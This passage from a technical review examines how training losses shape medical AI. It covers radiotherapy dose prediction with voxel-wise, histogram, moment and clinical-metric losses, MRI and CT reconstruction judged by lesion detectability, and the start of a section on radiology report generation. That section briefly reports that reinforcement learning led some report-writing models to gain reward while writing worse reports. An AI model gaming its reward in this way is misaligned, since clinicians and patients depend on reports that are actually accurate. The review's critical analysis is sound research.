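*Knowledge-based Radiation Treatment Planning* (2020) found that most earlier studies trained on mean squared error alone, which researchers liked for its simplicity and well-behaved gradient. *Optimization of Deep Learning Model for Denoising Dose Profiles in Proton Therapy* (Jawaid, 2026) still describes voxel-wise losses as the most common choice.

*DeepDoseNet* (2021) points out that the dose can change by about 15% per millimetre in modern treatments. Placing a steep edge slightly wrong therefore produces large errors, which dominate a squared-error loss. Mean absolute error, the average size of the errors without squaring, reduces this problem, but it still gives a voxel in the target the same weight as any other voxel in the body.

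Suppose a 200 cm³ target has a prescription of 70 Gy, and 99% of it receives at least 66.5 Gy in the clinical plan, including 5% that receives 67 Gy. If a network predicts 66 Gy for that 5% and the correct dose everywhere else, V95% falls from 99% to 94%, which would fail the requirement. But the mean absolute error rises by only 0.00016 Gy on a grid of 7.9 million voxels, each 2 mm wide.

### Losses based on the histogram

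In *Incorporating human and learned domain knowledge into training deep neural networks*, Nguyen, McBeth and colleagues (2019) proposed what they believe was the first loss for this task based on the dose-volume histogram. For a series of doses, they estimated the share of the structure that received more than each dose, using a sigmoid instead of a hard threshold. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted and true curves.

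They chose a gentle sigmoid even though a steeper one follows the histogram more closely, because steep curves gave the loss narrow valleys that are hard to find in training. They also kept squared error in the loss to guide the network towards a reasonable prediction before the histogram loss took effect. On its own, the histogram loss can be as low for a wrong prediction as for the right one. For example, if a structure has two voxels, doses of 1 and 2 produce the same histogram as doses of 2 and 1.

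Nguyen and colleagues used data from 70 prostate cancer patients, with 1,200 plans per patient that balanced dose to the target against dose to the organs in different ways. With squared error alone, the error in D95, the dose that at least 95% of the target receives, was 3.91% of the prescribed dose. It fell to 1.65% when they added both the histogram loss and an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network that learns to distinguish predicted doses from real ones. The histogram loss helped more than the adversarial loss. Neither clearly improved predictions of the mean dose to organs, which were already accurate with squared error alone. Training took 1.5 days with squared error, 2.3 with the histogram loss added and 3.8 with both additions.

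The 12,000 test plans came from only ten patients. Plans for the same patient share the same anatomy, so the very small p-values exaggerate the evidence that the gains would carry over to new patients.

Jhanwar, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Driven 3D Dose Prediction Using Moment-Based Loss Function*, avoided thresholds altogether. They summarised the doses d in each structure by moments:

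M_p = (average of d^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the mean dose, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose an organ has 99 voxels at 10 Gy and one at 50 Gy. The first moment is 10.4 Gy, while the tenth is 31.5 Gy. Matching the tenth moment therefore gives weight to hot spots that hardly affect the mean.

Adding three moments (p = 1, 2 and 10) to a mean absolute error loss reduced the average error in histogram metrics by 11% on 70 test patients with lung cancer. Voxel error and training time stayed about the same. The average error in histogram metrics was also 8% lower than with a sigmoid-based histogram loss, and training took about half as long. Predictions improved most for the spinal cord and oesophagus, and little or not at all for the lungs and heart.

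A designer can express clinical priorities by choosing which moments to use. Using only higher moments for the spinal cord improved the prediction of its maximum dose, and using only lower moments for the heart improved the prediction of its mean dose.

### Training on the clinic's own checklist

A hospital checks only particular points on the histogram, and *Clinical DVH metrics as a loss function for 3D dose prediction* (Gao, Staring and Dankers, 2026) puts those points directly into the loss. It uses the plan evaluation template of Leiden University Medical Center, which lists metrics for two targets, prescribed 70 Gy and 54.25 Gy, and 28 organs or parts of organs. Some entries are mandatory limits, such as a V95% of at least 98% for both targets. Others are aims, such as a mean dose of at most 28 Gy to each parotid, a large salivary gland. Plans often miss the aims when the tumour is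 close to the organ.

The data covered 174 patients with head and neck cancer. Gao and colleagues trained on the 137 treated up to July 2024 and tested on the 37 treated afterwards, which resembles how a hospital would use such a model.

D-metrics need no smoothing. The program sorts the doses in a structure from highest to lowest and takes the one at the required position. With 2 mm voxels, each holding 0.008 cm³, D0.03cc is the fourth-highest dose. If the dose in that voxel falls by 0.1 Gy and the order doesn't change, the metric also falls by 0.1 Gy. The gradient is therefore 1 for that voxel and 0 for all others. As training lowers its dose, another voxel takes fourth place and receives the gradient instead. The mean dose is even simpler because every voxel contributes equally.

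V-metrics count the voxels above a dose threshold, so, like any metric built on counting, they have zero gradient almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues replaced the step function at the threshold with a sigmoid of steepness k, and derived k from a limit on the error this introduces.

For a voxel whose dose is a distance z from the threshold, the step and the sigmoid differ by 1/(1 + e^(k|z|)). This is never more than one half, and it shrinks quickly with distance. Let q be the share of voxels within a margin m of the threshold. Each of these adds an error of at most 1/2, and each of the others adds at most e^(−km). The error in the V-metric is therefore at most

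q/2 + (1 − q) · e^(−km)

Requiring this to be no larger than a tolerance ε gives

k ≥ (1/m) · ln[(1 − q)/(ε − q/2)]

The method takes q from the training plans and uses the smallest k that satisfies the formula, because a larger k makes the curve steeper and leaves fewer voxels with a useful gradient. The method works only if q is less than twice the tolerance.

Gao and colleagues set a margin of 0.5 Gy and a tolerance of 1%, and report steepness values of 209 for the lower-dose target and 176 for the higher-dose one. These values are hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives a minimum steepness of 9.2 if doses are in grays and 645 if they are divided by 70, as they were for training. On the second scale, which seems more likely, the reported curves are not steep enough to guarantee an error below 1%, and the bound on the error exceeds 20%. The actual error is probably much smaller,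 since most of a well-covered target lies several grays above the threshold.

Tests of other steepness values better support the choice. The average error in the target metrics was lowest with the reported steepness, at 0.491 percentage points, compared with 0.564 with a value of 100 for both targets, 0.500 with 300, and 0.563 with 400 or 500. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, so the exact steepness seems to matter little within this range.

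The full loss was

L = MAE + 0.5 · Σ w · |M_predicted − M_clinical|

where MAE is the mean absolute error and M runs over all the metrics in the template. The weight w was 1 for target metrics and 0.1 for organ metrics, to reflect the higher priority of the targets. Someone at another hospital might reasonably choose a different ratio.

### Better target coverage, slightly worse voxels

Gao and colleagues trained the same U-Net with four losses. The target and organ errors in the table are average differences between the predicted and clinical values of the template's metrics. The voxel error is the mean absolute error over the whole dose grid.

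| Loss | Target error (percentage points) | Organ error (Gy) | Voxel error (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.544 | 2.103 | 1.300 |
| MAE + histogram | 0.992 | 2.162 | 1.385 |
| MAE + histogram + clinical metrics | 0.567 | 1.933 | 1.389 |
| MAE + clinical metrics | 0.491 | 1.999 | 1.370 |

Adding the clinical metrics to MAE cut the target error by 68% and raised the voxel error by 5%. A team choosing among the four models by voxel error would have picked plain MAE, which had the largest target error.

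Only the model trained with MAE plus clinical metrics met both of the hospital's mandatory target limits that were reported, in every test case: a V95% of at least 98% and a D0.03cc of at most 110% of the prescription. The models trained with the other losses predicted too little dose or hot spots in some targets. All four models met the mandatory limits for organs.

Gao and colleagues used a later, more efficient histogram loss than the one by Nguyen and colleagues, and they did not test moments. Their results therefore don't rank the clinical metrics against every earlier loss. One likely reason the clinical metrics did better than the histogram loss is that matching a whole curve spreads the correction over many doses that nobody checks.

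The choice of loss also mattered more than the choice of network. With the new loss, five network designs had target errors between 0.491 and 0.699, and the plain U-Net tied for the best. Computing the loss requires the outlines of all 30 structures, which would normally slow training. Storing them as the bits of a single number per voxel cut the time for one pass through the training data from 241 to 43 seconds.

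These results come from one hospital with one planning protocol. The target and organ errors average the same differences that the new loss minimises, so a network trained with that loss should be expected to match measures such as V95%. Meeting the limits is a somewhat more independent test, because the loss contains the clinical plan's values and not the limits. Matching those values also means that the loss penalises a network for predicting less dose to a salivary gland than the planner achieved.

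### Whether better predictions make better plans

Gao and colleagues did not turn their predictions into deliverable plans, and earlier work suggests that the results of that step are hard to foresee. Babier, Mahmood and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of evaluating the complete automated knowledge-based planning pipeline*, combined two prediction models with two optimisation methods on 87 patients with throat cancer. The models were a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. One optimisation method was dose mimicking. The other, inverse planning, uses the prediction to estimate a weight for each planning goal and then optimises those goals directly. The table shows how often a dose met all the criteria that the patient's clinical plan had met.

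| | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dose | 24.1% | 78.2% |
| Plan from inverse planning | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Plan from dose mimicking | 41.4% | 56.3% |

The neural network's predictions looked far worse but led to the best plans. They mainly gave too much dose to the jawbone, and inverse planning corrected most of these errors because it has a separate goal of keeping that dose low. Dose mimicking corrected fewer because its only goal is a plan no worse than the prediction. With both methods, plans based on the random forest's predictions were somewhat less compliant than the predictions themselves. Perfect compliance in the 37 predictions from Leiden therefore doesn't guarantee compliant plans.

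A larger comparison also found that voxel error only partly predicts plan quality. *OpenKBP-Opt* (Babier, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) fed the predictions of 19 models for 100 patients into four versions of dose mimicking, which produced 7,600 plans. The correlation between a model's rank on voxel error and the rank of its plans was between 0.50 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The combination of model and dose mimicking version that met the most clinical criteria, 77.0%, used the model ranked 16th on voxel error. The reference plans met 69.7%, so matching a reference plan exactly is not always the best result for a patient.

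The optimisers in that comparison used up to 107 summaries of the predicted dose, such as the mean and maximum dose in each organ, rather than copying it voxel by voxel. An error that leaves those summaries unchanged would not affect the plan, so a loss based on clinical metrics that improves the summaries might help more than one that reduces voxel error. Testing this would require training the same network with each loss and then making plans from its predictions, a step that both Jhanwar and colleagues and Gao and colleagues consider necessary.

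Changing the second step can also improve plans while the predictions stay the same. In *RadOncGym*, Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adjust the weights of 12 planning goals for 60 of these patients, using ten predictions for each. The plans met 82.0% of the clinical criteria, up from 77.9% with equal weights. This was a research benchmark with simplified beams.

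Another approach omits the separate dose prediction. *4D Pencil Beam Treatment Plan with Conditional Weight Predictions* (2026) describes a network that outputs the beam weights. A physical model calculates the resulting dose, and the loss penalises insufficient target coverage and excessive maximum doses. Because this dose comes from actual beam settings, such a network can be trained directly for clinical goals without copying an old plan.

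### Outline accuracy and dose

Every dose metric also depends on the outlines. Suppose a spinal cord fills 1,000 voxels of 0.008 cm³. The four nearest the tumour receive 52 Gy and the rest at most 48 Gy. If an automatic outline leaves out those four voxels, its Dice score is 0.998, but the calculated D0.03cc is at most 48 Gy. The true value is 52 Gy, which exceeds a limit of 50 Gy. Leaving out four voxels on the far side instead would give the same Dice score but no error in D0.03cc.

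*Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* describes how, for salivary glands too, a small error where the dose changes steeply can matter more than a large one where the dose is low and even. McCullum, Wahid and colleagues (2024), in *OAR-Weighted Dice Score*, propose a version of the Dice score that accounts for how close a target outline comes to nearby organs and how sensitive those organs are to radiation. They suggest using it in a loss.

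Automatic outlines often change the dose very little. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reviews several studies that found small, acceptable differences. In *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, structures met their dose limits in 93.9% of cases with automatic outlines and 95.1% with manual ones. But 24.6% of the violations appeared only with the automatic outlines. The dose to small organs can change much more. *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation* reports average dose changes of 1% to 12% for most organs in the brain region, but 25% to 143% for the tear glands.

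The largest of these experiments is by Rashad, Karki and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Clinical Equivalence Findings from DVH and NTCP Metrics*. They made 3,135 plans for 209 patients, using one manual and four automatic sets of organ outlines, and found only weak correlations between the Dice score and the change in organ dose. Even so, researchers who develop outlining methods rarely measure dose. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of networks that outline radiotherapy targets from prompts, all of which reported the Dice score without assessing the dose.

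Rashad and colleagues also estimated the probability of complications, such as a permanently dry mouth, with a standard model of how organs respond to radiation. When they simulated larger errors in positioning the patient, switching outlines generally changed the histogram metrics less but the estimated complication risk more. They conclude that histogram metrics may be poor proxies for clinical effects. The complication risks were calculated from a model, so the experiment cannot show which measure better predicts patient outcomes.

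## Reconstructing and denoising scans

MRI and CT scanners record measurements that software reconstructs into an image. MRI measures spatial frequencies, which describe how finely brightness varies across the body, and CT measures how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body from many angles. Taking fewer MRI measurements shortens the scan, and using fewer X-rays lowers the radiation dose, but both make the image worse, so researchers train networks to restore it. The usual losses measure how closely the restored image matches a better one, but a clinic needs the person reading the scan to be able to find the abnormality. In several experiments, networks trained on the usual losses raised the standard image scores without keeping small lesions visible. Adding a lesion-finding task to the loss can help, but the evidence comes mostly from simulated lesions.

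### Pixel error and structural similarity

Researchers often make training data by degrading a good scan on a computer, for example by discarding MRI measurements or adding noise to CT data. The network receives the degraded image, and the original serves as the label. This gives a correct value for every pixel without needing an expert, whereas a loss based on finding lesions requires someone to know where the lesions are.

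The common losses are mean squared error, mean absolute error (also called L1) and one minus the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two images in small windows, often 7 or 11 pixels wide. For a window x in the output and the same window y in the reference, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1. An output window with the right pattern and mean brightness but half the contrast scores about 0.8. The whole image's score is the average over all windows.

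The survey *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for training on SSIM, which is that it matches human visual perception better than pixel-wise differences do. Many teams combine SSIM with pixel-wise losses. *CRUNet-MR-Univ* (2026), a network for heart MRI, weights absolute and squared error at 0.5 each and SSIM at 1. *FM-Recon* (2026), also for heart MRI, uses the same three terms and adds the squared error of the spatial frequencies.

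Researchers mostly judge the results by SSIM and by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / MSE)

A gain of 3 decibels (dB) in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means half the squared error. A network trained on squared error is therefore also trained to raise PSNR, so the loss closely matches the metric.

Neither SSIM nor PSNR responds much to a small lesion. In an image of 320 × 320 pixels, a lesion 3 pixels wide overlaps only 81 of the 98,596 7-pixel windows used to compute SSIM. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all 81, the image's score would drop by less than 0.001. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, would change the PSNR of a brain scan by about 0.03 dB, assuming that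 the squared error inside the stroke is 100 times that elsewhere. By comparison, a good denoising network can raise PSNR by 4 dB.

### The average of the possible images

A degraded scan is usually compatible with several originals. Suppose a scan leaves it unclear whether a faint spot is present. Among similar-looking training scans, 20% had a spot with a contrast (brightness above the surroundings) of 50 and 80% had no spot, but the network has to output one value.

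| Contrast of the spot in the output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10 |
| 10 | 400 | 16 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 40 |

If a pixel has a 20% chance of containing a spot with a value of 50, and is otherwise 0, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible values, 10 (0.2 × 50). The average always minimizes expected squared error, and *One Step Is Optimal* (Sereda and Jha, 2026) bases its analysis of CT denoising on this fact. Averaging also blurs, because if the edge of an organ could be in any of several positions, the average of those images shows a gradual slope. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which here is 0, so training on it would remove the spot completely.

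A reader may miss a spot of contrast 10, and one who sees it cannot tell whether it represents a certain spot of contrast 10 or a 20% chance of a spot of contrast 50. In an outlining task, an output of 0.2 can at least be read as a probability, but the pixel values in an image are not on a probability scale.

Lower contrast is not always harmful, however. If the network also reduces the noise fivefold, the spot stands out as clearly as before. Judging a restored image therefore requires a measure that accounts for both the lesion and the noise.

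### Model observers and detectability

A model observer is a program that does a reader's task, such as deciding whether an image contains a lesion. It turns each image into a single score, which should be higher when the lesion is present. Lesion detectability, written d′, measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of image:

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores with and without the lesion, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. If the means are 12 and 10 and both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. For scores that follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, or a 76% chance of picking the image with the lesion from a pair.

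The simplest model observer multiplies the image by a template of the lesion, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. The Hotelling observer adjusts the template to allow for how noise in different pixels varies together, which gives the highest d′ of any observer that adds up weighted pixels. This adjustment is hard to calculate for large images, as Li, Li and Anastasio (2022) explain in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*. The channelized Hotelling observer avoids the problem by first reducing the image to the outputs of a few filters. With filters that resemble human vision and some added random noise, it can approximate human performance.

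### Better scores without better detection

Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, compared SSIM and squared error as training losses. They trained U-Nets on 4,000 brain MRI images with some of the measurements removed. They always kept the lowest spatial frequencies, and kept every second, third, fourth or fifth of the rest. Four human observers, none of them radiologists, then picked which image in a pair had a small blurred disk at its centre. Each observer judged 200 pairs per condition.

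| Higher frequencies kept | Correct choices, squared-error training | Correct choices, SSIM training | SSIM score, squared-error training | SSIM score, SSIM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no network) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Every second | 92.8% | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.917 |
| Every third | 79.9% | 77.6% | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Every fourth | 77.6% | 76.0% | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| Every fifth | 67.6% | 64.1% | 0.805 | 0.844 |

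Training on SSIM gave a better SSIM score every time but did not help people find the disk. Their accuracy was 1 to 3.5 points lower than with squared-error training, although with four observers this is weak evidence that squared error is the better loss. SSIM is more clearly a poor guide to scan speed. A team relying on it would keep every third frequency instead of every second one because the score is slightly higher, but the observers were 13 to 14 points less accurate at that setting.

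In *End-to-End AI-Based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied real knee injuries. They trained a network on images made from complete measurements to detect tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. They then tested it on 37 people with 205 labelled tears, using four methods to reconstruct the images from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements.

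| Reconstruction | Tears found, a quarter of the measurements | Tears found, an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements set to zero | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| CG-SENSE (conventional) | 36.1% | 15.1% |
| U-Net | 33.7% | 20.5% |
| VarNet (a network that also uses a model of the scanner) | 42.9% | 36.6% |

With complete measurements, the detector found 70.7% of the tears. At the fourfold speed-up, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in SSIM between slices where the detector found the tear and slices where it missed one. This held for all the methods, so SSIM did not predict which tears the detector would miss.

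The detector's results may overstate how much the networks removed. When Zhao and colleagues retrained it on VarNet images, it found 137 of the 205 tears in those images (66.8%), with 57 false detections. The original detector had found 145 in the complete images, with 77 false detections. Zhao and colleagues worry that the retrained detector was overfitting, marking tears that the reconstruction had already erased. But it was tested on separate patients, so a simpler explanation is that many tears were still visible and the original detector missed them because it had not been trained on VarNet images. That lack of training would then partly explain the SSIM result.

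In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested whether a model observer could tell a short line from two neighbouring dots in simulated brain scans. To keep the observer from outperforming people, they trained it only on signals that a human reader had always identified correctly. A U-Net trained on squared error had significantly higher PSNR and SSIM than a conventional reconstruction of the same data. However, with about a fifth of the measurements, the observer's AUC on the U-Net's images was about 25% lower than on complete scans for 4 mm signals, and 5% lower for 5 mm signals. The U-Net still did slightly better than the conventional method at the same speed, but the improvement was smaller than its PSNR and SSIM would lead one to expect.

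Choosing a method's settings by PSNR can have the same effect as training on it. Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, inserted lesions into CT scans from 40 patients and tested nine combinations of radiation dose and number of angles. When tuned for PSNR, total variation, a conventional method that favours smooth areas with sharp edges, had a lower lesion AUC than simple filtered reconstruction in all nine. A method that used a denoising network beat total variation in all nine, but was never significantly better than the simple reconstruction. Abo Oraig developed this analysis after seeing results, so the individual comparisons need confirmation.

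### Putting an observer into the loss

Lantz, Sidky and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing signal detectability in learning-based CT reconstruction*, added a term inspired by model observers to the loss for breast CT. They simulated 1,000 breast images, each scanned from only 128 angles, and first trained a U-Net on squared error alone. They then trained it for one more pass through the data with the loss

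L = MSE − λ · average of { s · [f(y + s′) − f(y)] }

Here f is the network, y is a degraded image, s is a small bright spot, and s′ is the same spot as it would appear in the degraded image. The program restores each image with and without the spot and subtracts the results to get the network's response to the spot. It then multiplies this response by s, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is large if the spot survives and near zero if the network erases it. The weight λ sets how much this total counts relative to squared error.

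The test used 1,000 noisy versions of one breast image with a spot half as bright as in training, and 1,000 without the spot. An ideal observer with access to the X-ray measurements would detect the spot with an AUC of 0.86. On images from a network trained on squared error alone, a channelized Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though this network had the lowest squared error of all those tested.

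The degraded image still contained the spot, and when Lantz and colleagues mixed some of that image back into the network's output, the AUC rose to as much as 0.80. Mixing is a useful baseline because it needs no new loss. The new loss gave a higher AUC than mixing at any given squared error when the training spots were in random places, but only at low squared error when the training spot was always in the same place.

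The experiment did not determine how large λ should be. The AUC tended to keep rising with λ, while the images deteriorated "beyond any acceptable clinical standard". Judging from the formula, this seems to happen because exaggerating the spot always increases the reward (doubling the response to the spot doubles it), and the new term has no penalty for noise. Lantz and colleagues suggest choosing λ with a weaker model observer, intended to stand in for a human reader. Its AUC peaked at a λ of 0.005 for random positions and 0.007 for a fixed one.

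Li and colleagues trained the observer and the denoising network together on lung CT images with nodules. Their loss was a weighted average of squared error and the observer's classification error. Training on squared error alone had given an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58 for nodules in random positions, and deeper networks did worse. Giving the observer's error 70% of the weight improved the AUC considerably and hardly changed the image scores (SSIM fell from 0.942 to 0.939). At 99%, the AUC was higher still, but SSIM fell to 0.876 and the images looked blurred.

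*A detection-task-specific deep-learning method* (2025) passes restored and reference scans of blood flow in the heart through an observer's filters and penalises the difference between the outputs. *Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) feeds the restored image to a network already trained on a clinical task and adds that network's error to the loss. Some teams simply give more weight to pixels inside known lesions, but Mai and colleagues note that none of the studies of this kind in their review tested the result with readers.

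All these losses depend on the task the designer chooses. Li and colleagues changed the task after training, and detection always got worse. The drop was much larger when they trained with nodules in a fixed position and tested with random positions than the other way round. Training with varied lesions therefore seems safer, but in the breast CT study, random positions produced more spurious bright features than a fixed one. Neither study tested whether a loss built around round spots would preserve a thin fracture line or a faint, spread-out area of inflammation.

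### How lesion contrast changes the result

Sereda and Jha tested denoising networks on abdominal CT scans from a public dataset, which pairs patients' full-dose scans with simulated low-dose versions. They inserted smooth round lesions with a radius of 4 pixels at three contrasts, measured in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. They used a channelized Hotelling observer to measure d′ before and after denoising. They trained each of three network designs in three ways, from three random starting points, for 27 runs in total. The table shows two of the training methods, one that used full-dose scans as the reference and another, Noise2Void, that used only noisy scans.

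| Lesion contrast | d′ before denoising | Change, full-dose reference | Change, Noise2Void |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 HU | 1.51 | +2.4% | +0.3% |
| 80 HU | 3.03 | +1.6% | −0.7% |
| 160 HU | 6.06 | −6.6% | −8.1% |

Detectability at 160 HU fell in all 27 runs. Training with a full-dose reference raised PSNR by about 4 dB and improved SSIM, but detectability still fell. It fell by a similar amount with Noise2Void, which changed PSNR by less than 0.5 dB, so the drop does not seem to depend on how much PSNR improves.

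Detectability fell most for the most obvious lesions, but the drop would probably matter little for this task, since a d′ of 6.06 and a value 7% lower both correspond to an AUC above 0.999. At 40 HU, where detection is difficult, the AUC would rise from about 0.857 to 0.863 with the full-dose reference. The experiment shows that a large gain in PSNR brought almost no gain in detection, but it does not show that denoising hides faint lesions. There was little to gain, since even the full-dose scans had a d′ only about 2% higher than the low-dose ones.

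This is a much milder result than the AUC of 0.53 in the breast CT study. The lesions here were larger, and the low-dose scans had lost less information. A hospital would need to test a network at the dose it plans to use, with lesions of the size and contrast it needs to find.

### Invented detail

A common remedy for blurring is an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network trained to distinguish restored images from real ones. *Augment to Augment* (2025), on improving images from weak MRI scanners, adds an adversarial loss to absolute error and SSIM to reduce blurring. If real spots always have a contrast of 50, the second network could identify a restored image by a spot with a contrast of 10. The adversarial loss therefore pushes the restoration network to draw the spot at full strength or leave it out.

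If the scan does not show which is right, the network will often be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 uncertain places like the one in the earlier example, and 200 of them contain a real spot. A network that drew realistic spots in a random 20% of the places would show 40 of the real spots, miss the other 160, and add 160 false ones. Its images would look sharper, but its expected squared error would be 800, twice that of the blurred answer.

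Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses the word for both adding and removing important features, and shows published examples of an extra fold in a brain and a missing meniscal tear. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) shows a CT image in which an adversarial network, used for sharpening, added a plaque-like structure and made an area of fat look like air. Air in the wrong place can be a sign of serious illness, and radiologists learn to look for even small amounts.

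Checking the restored image against the original measurements will miss some invented details. If a fast MRI scan skipped certain spatial frequencies, a network can add any detail consisting only of those frequencies without contradicting the data. Mai and colleagues point out that the range of such details grows as scans get faster, so the check is least reliable when the network has to fill in the most.

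False features can also appear without adversarial training. Abo Oraig's method, which used a denoiser trained on squared error, produced 0.43 false lesion-like blobs per image when tested on small images unlike its training images, compared with 0.03 for total variation. Sereda and Jha, whose test scans resembled the training scans, found no clear increase in false lesion-like signals after denoising. However, they looked only for signals like the lesions they had inserted, so they could have missed other kinds of false features.

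Keeping the unprocessed image available gives radiologists some protection against errors introduced by processing. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) gives the example of a radiologist who switches off a smoothing option after judging that it has smoothed a lesion too much. This works only if something in the image makes the radiologist suspicious, and a false detail that looks realistic may not.

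### From synthetic lesions to radiologists

Most of these experiments use synthetic lesions because d′ requires many images that are known with certainty to contain or lack a lesion. Real examples are also scarce. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found none that used a dataset assembled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. A network can therefore lead the public rankings without being tested on the small, urgent findings it might erase.

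Synthetic lesions make the task easier and less realistic. Herman and colleagues always put the disk in the centre, while a radiologist has to search the whole scan without knowing what might be there. Sereda and Jha added their lesions after the CT image had been reconstructed, so the scanning process did not distort them as it would have distorted real ones.

Reader studies avoid these problems but are rare. Mai and colleagues found that only 18 of the 263 studies recorded both an image score and a reader's assessment of the same data. None reported how well the two agreed in ranking images. The count comes mainly from titles and abstracts, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

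In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, the network did not recover lesions that became invisible when the CT dose was reduced. Two readers found 83.0% of lesions at the standard dose, whether the scans were reconstructed with deep learning or a conventional method. With deep learning, they found 65.2% at a medium dose and 58.9% at a low dose, and neither result differed significantly from the conventional method.

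*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared a network that sharpens images with an ordinary deep learning reconstruction. Three readers found about as many metastases with either method, but their total false detections fell from 332 to 244 with the sharpening network. An overall score based on the readers' confidence rose from 0.797 to 0.842, a small but significant improvement. The sharper images seem to have helped readers dismiss harmless spots, so sharpening does not necessarily mislead them. Both studies compared whole reconstruction methods, so they cannot show how much the training loss contributed.

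Even a favourable reader study can include too few small lesions to be reassuring. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison, in 66 examinations, of a two-minute brain MRI reconstructed with machine learning and a standard ten-minute scan. Two neuroradiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of them and rated the overall diagnostic quality as no different. In the remaining case, a tiny spot, possibly a recent stroke, was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan's thicker slices may have contributed, and a single case cannot show how often this would happen.

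## Writing radiology reports

Researchers have trained networks to draft the reports radiologists write about scans, mostly for chest X-rays. The networks usually learn to predict each next word of a radiologist's report, and this training gives a word that reverses the diagnosis no more weight than any other. Reinforcement learning can instead train a network to improve a score for the report's clinical content. In recent experiments, it raised such scores considerably and also raised some scores not used in training, though by less. It also led some models to gain reward by writing worse reports.

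### Predicting the next word

The network writes a report one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss is cross-entropy at each token of the radiologist's report, averaged over the report:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | image, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is token t of the reference report and T is the number of tokens. During training, the network always receives the radiologist's earlier words, even where it would have generated different ones, so the loss is never computed on a whole report that the network generated by itself.

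A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can need urgent treatment. Suppose 5% of the patients in the training data have one, and the reports of all the others include "there is no pneumothorax". A network that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average cross-entropy of 0.20 at that word. Reading the image perfectly would reduce this to zero, but would lower the average loss over a 50-word report by only 0.004. Learning which of two equally common phrasings a hospital prefers would reduce the loss by 0.69 at one word, or 0.014 averaged over the report, with no benefit to the patient. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, attribute many false statements to networks writing frequent phrases such as "no pneumothorax" without checking the image.

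Traditional metrics for generated text have a similar weakness. BLEU-2 combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of its word pairs that do, and penalises outputs that are too short. If the radiologist wrote "the heart size is normal and there is pneumothorax", the output "the heart size is normal and there is no pneumothorax" would score about 0.84 out of 1, despite missing the pneumothorax.

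| Generated sentence | Diagnosis | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| the heart size is normal and there is no pneumothorax | Wrong | 0.84 |
| normal heart size with a pneumothorax | Right | 0.22 |

### Scoring the clinical content

Clinical metrics are meant to compare what the two reports assert. CheXbert is a classifier that labels a report for 14 categories, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and comparing its labels for the two reports gives an F1 score. This score would reflect the extra "no", but it doesn't cover findings outside the 14 categories. RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, for example that an opacity is in the right lung, and its F1 score measures how many of these the reports share. RadCliQ is a weighted mix of word-based and clinical measures, and lower values are better.

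Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to list the errors in a report. It looks for false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, and comparisons with earlier scans that the report invents or leaves out. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A report with four matched findings, one false finding and one missed finding scores 4/6, or 0.67.

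Ostmeier and colleagues tested the metrics on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric and the radiologists' counts, where a tau of 1 means identical rankings.

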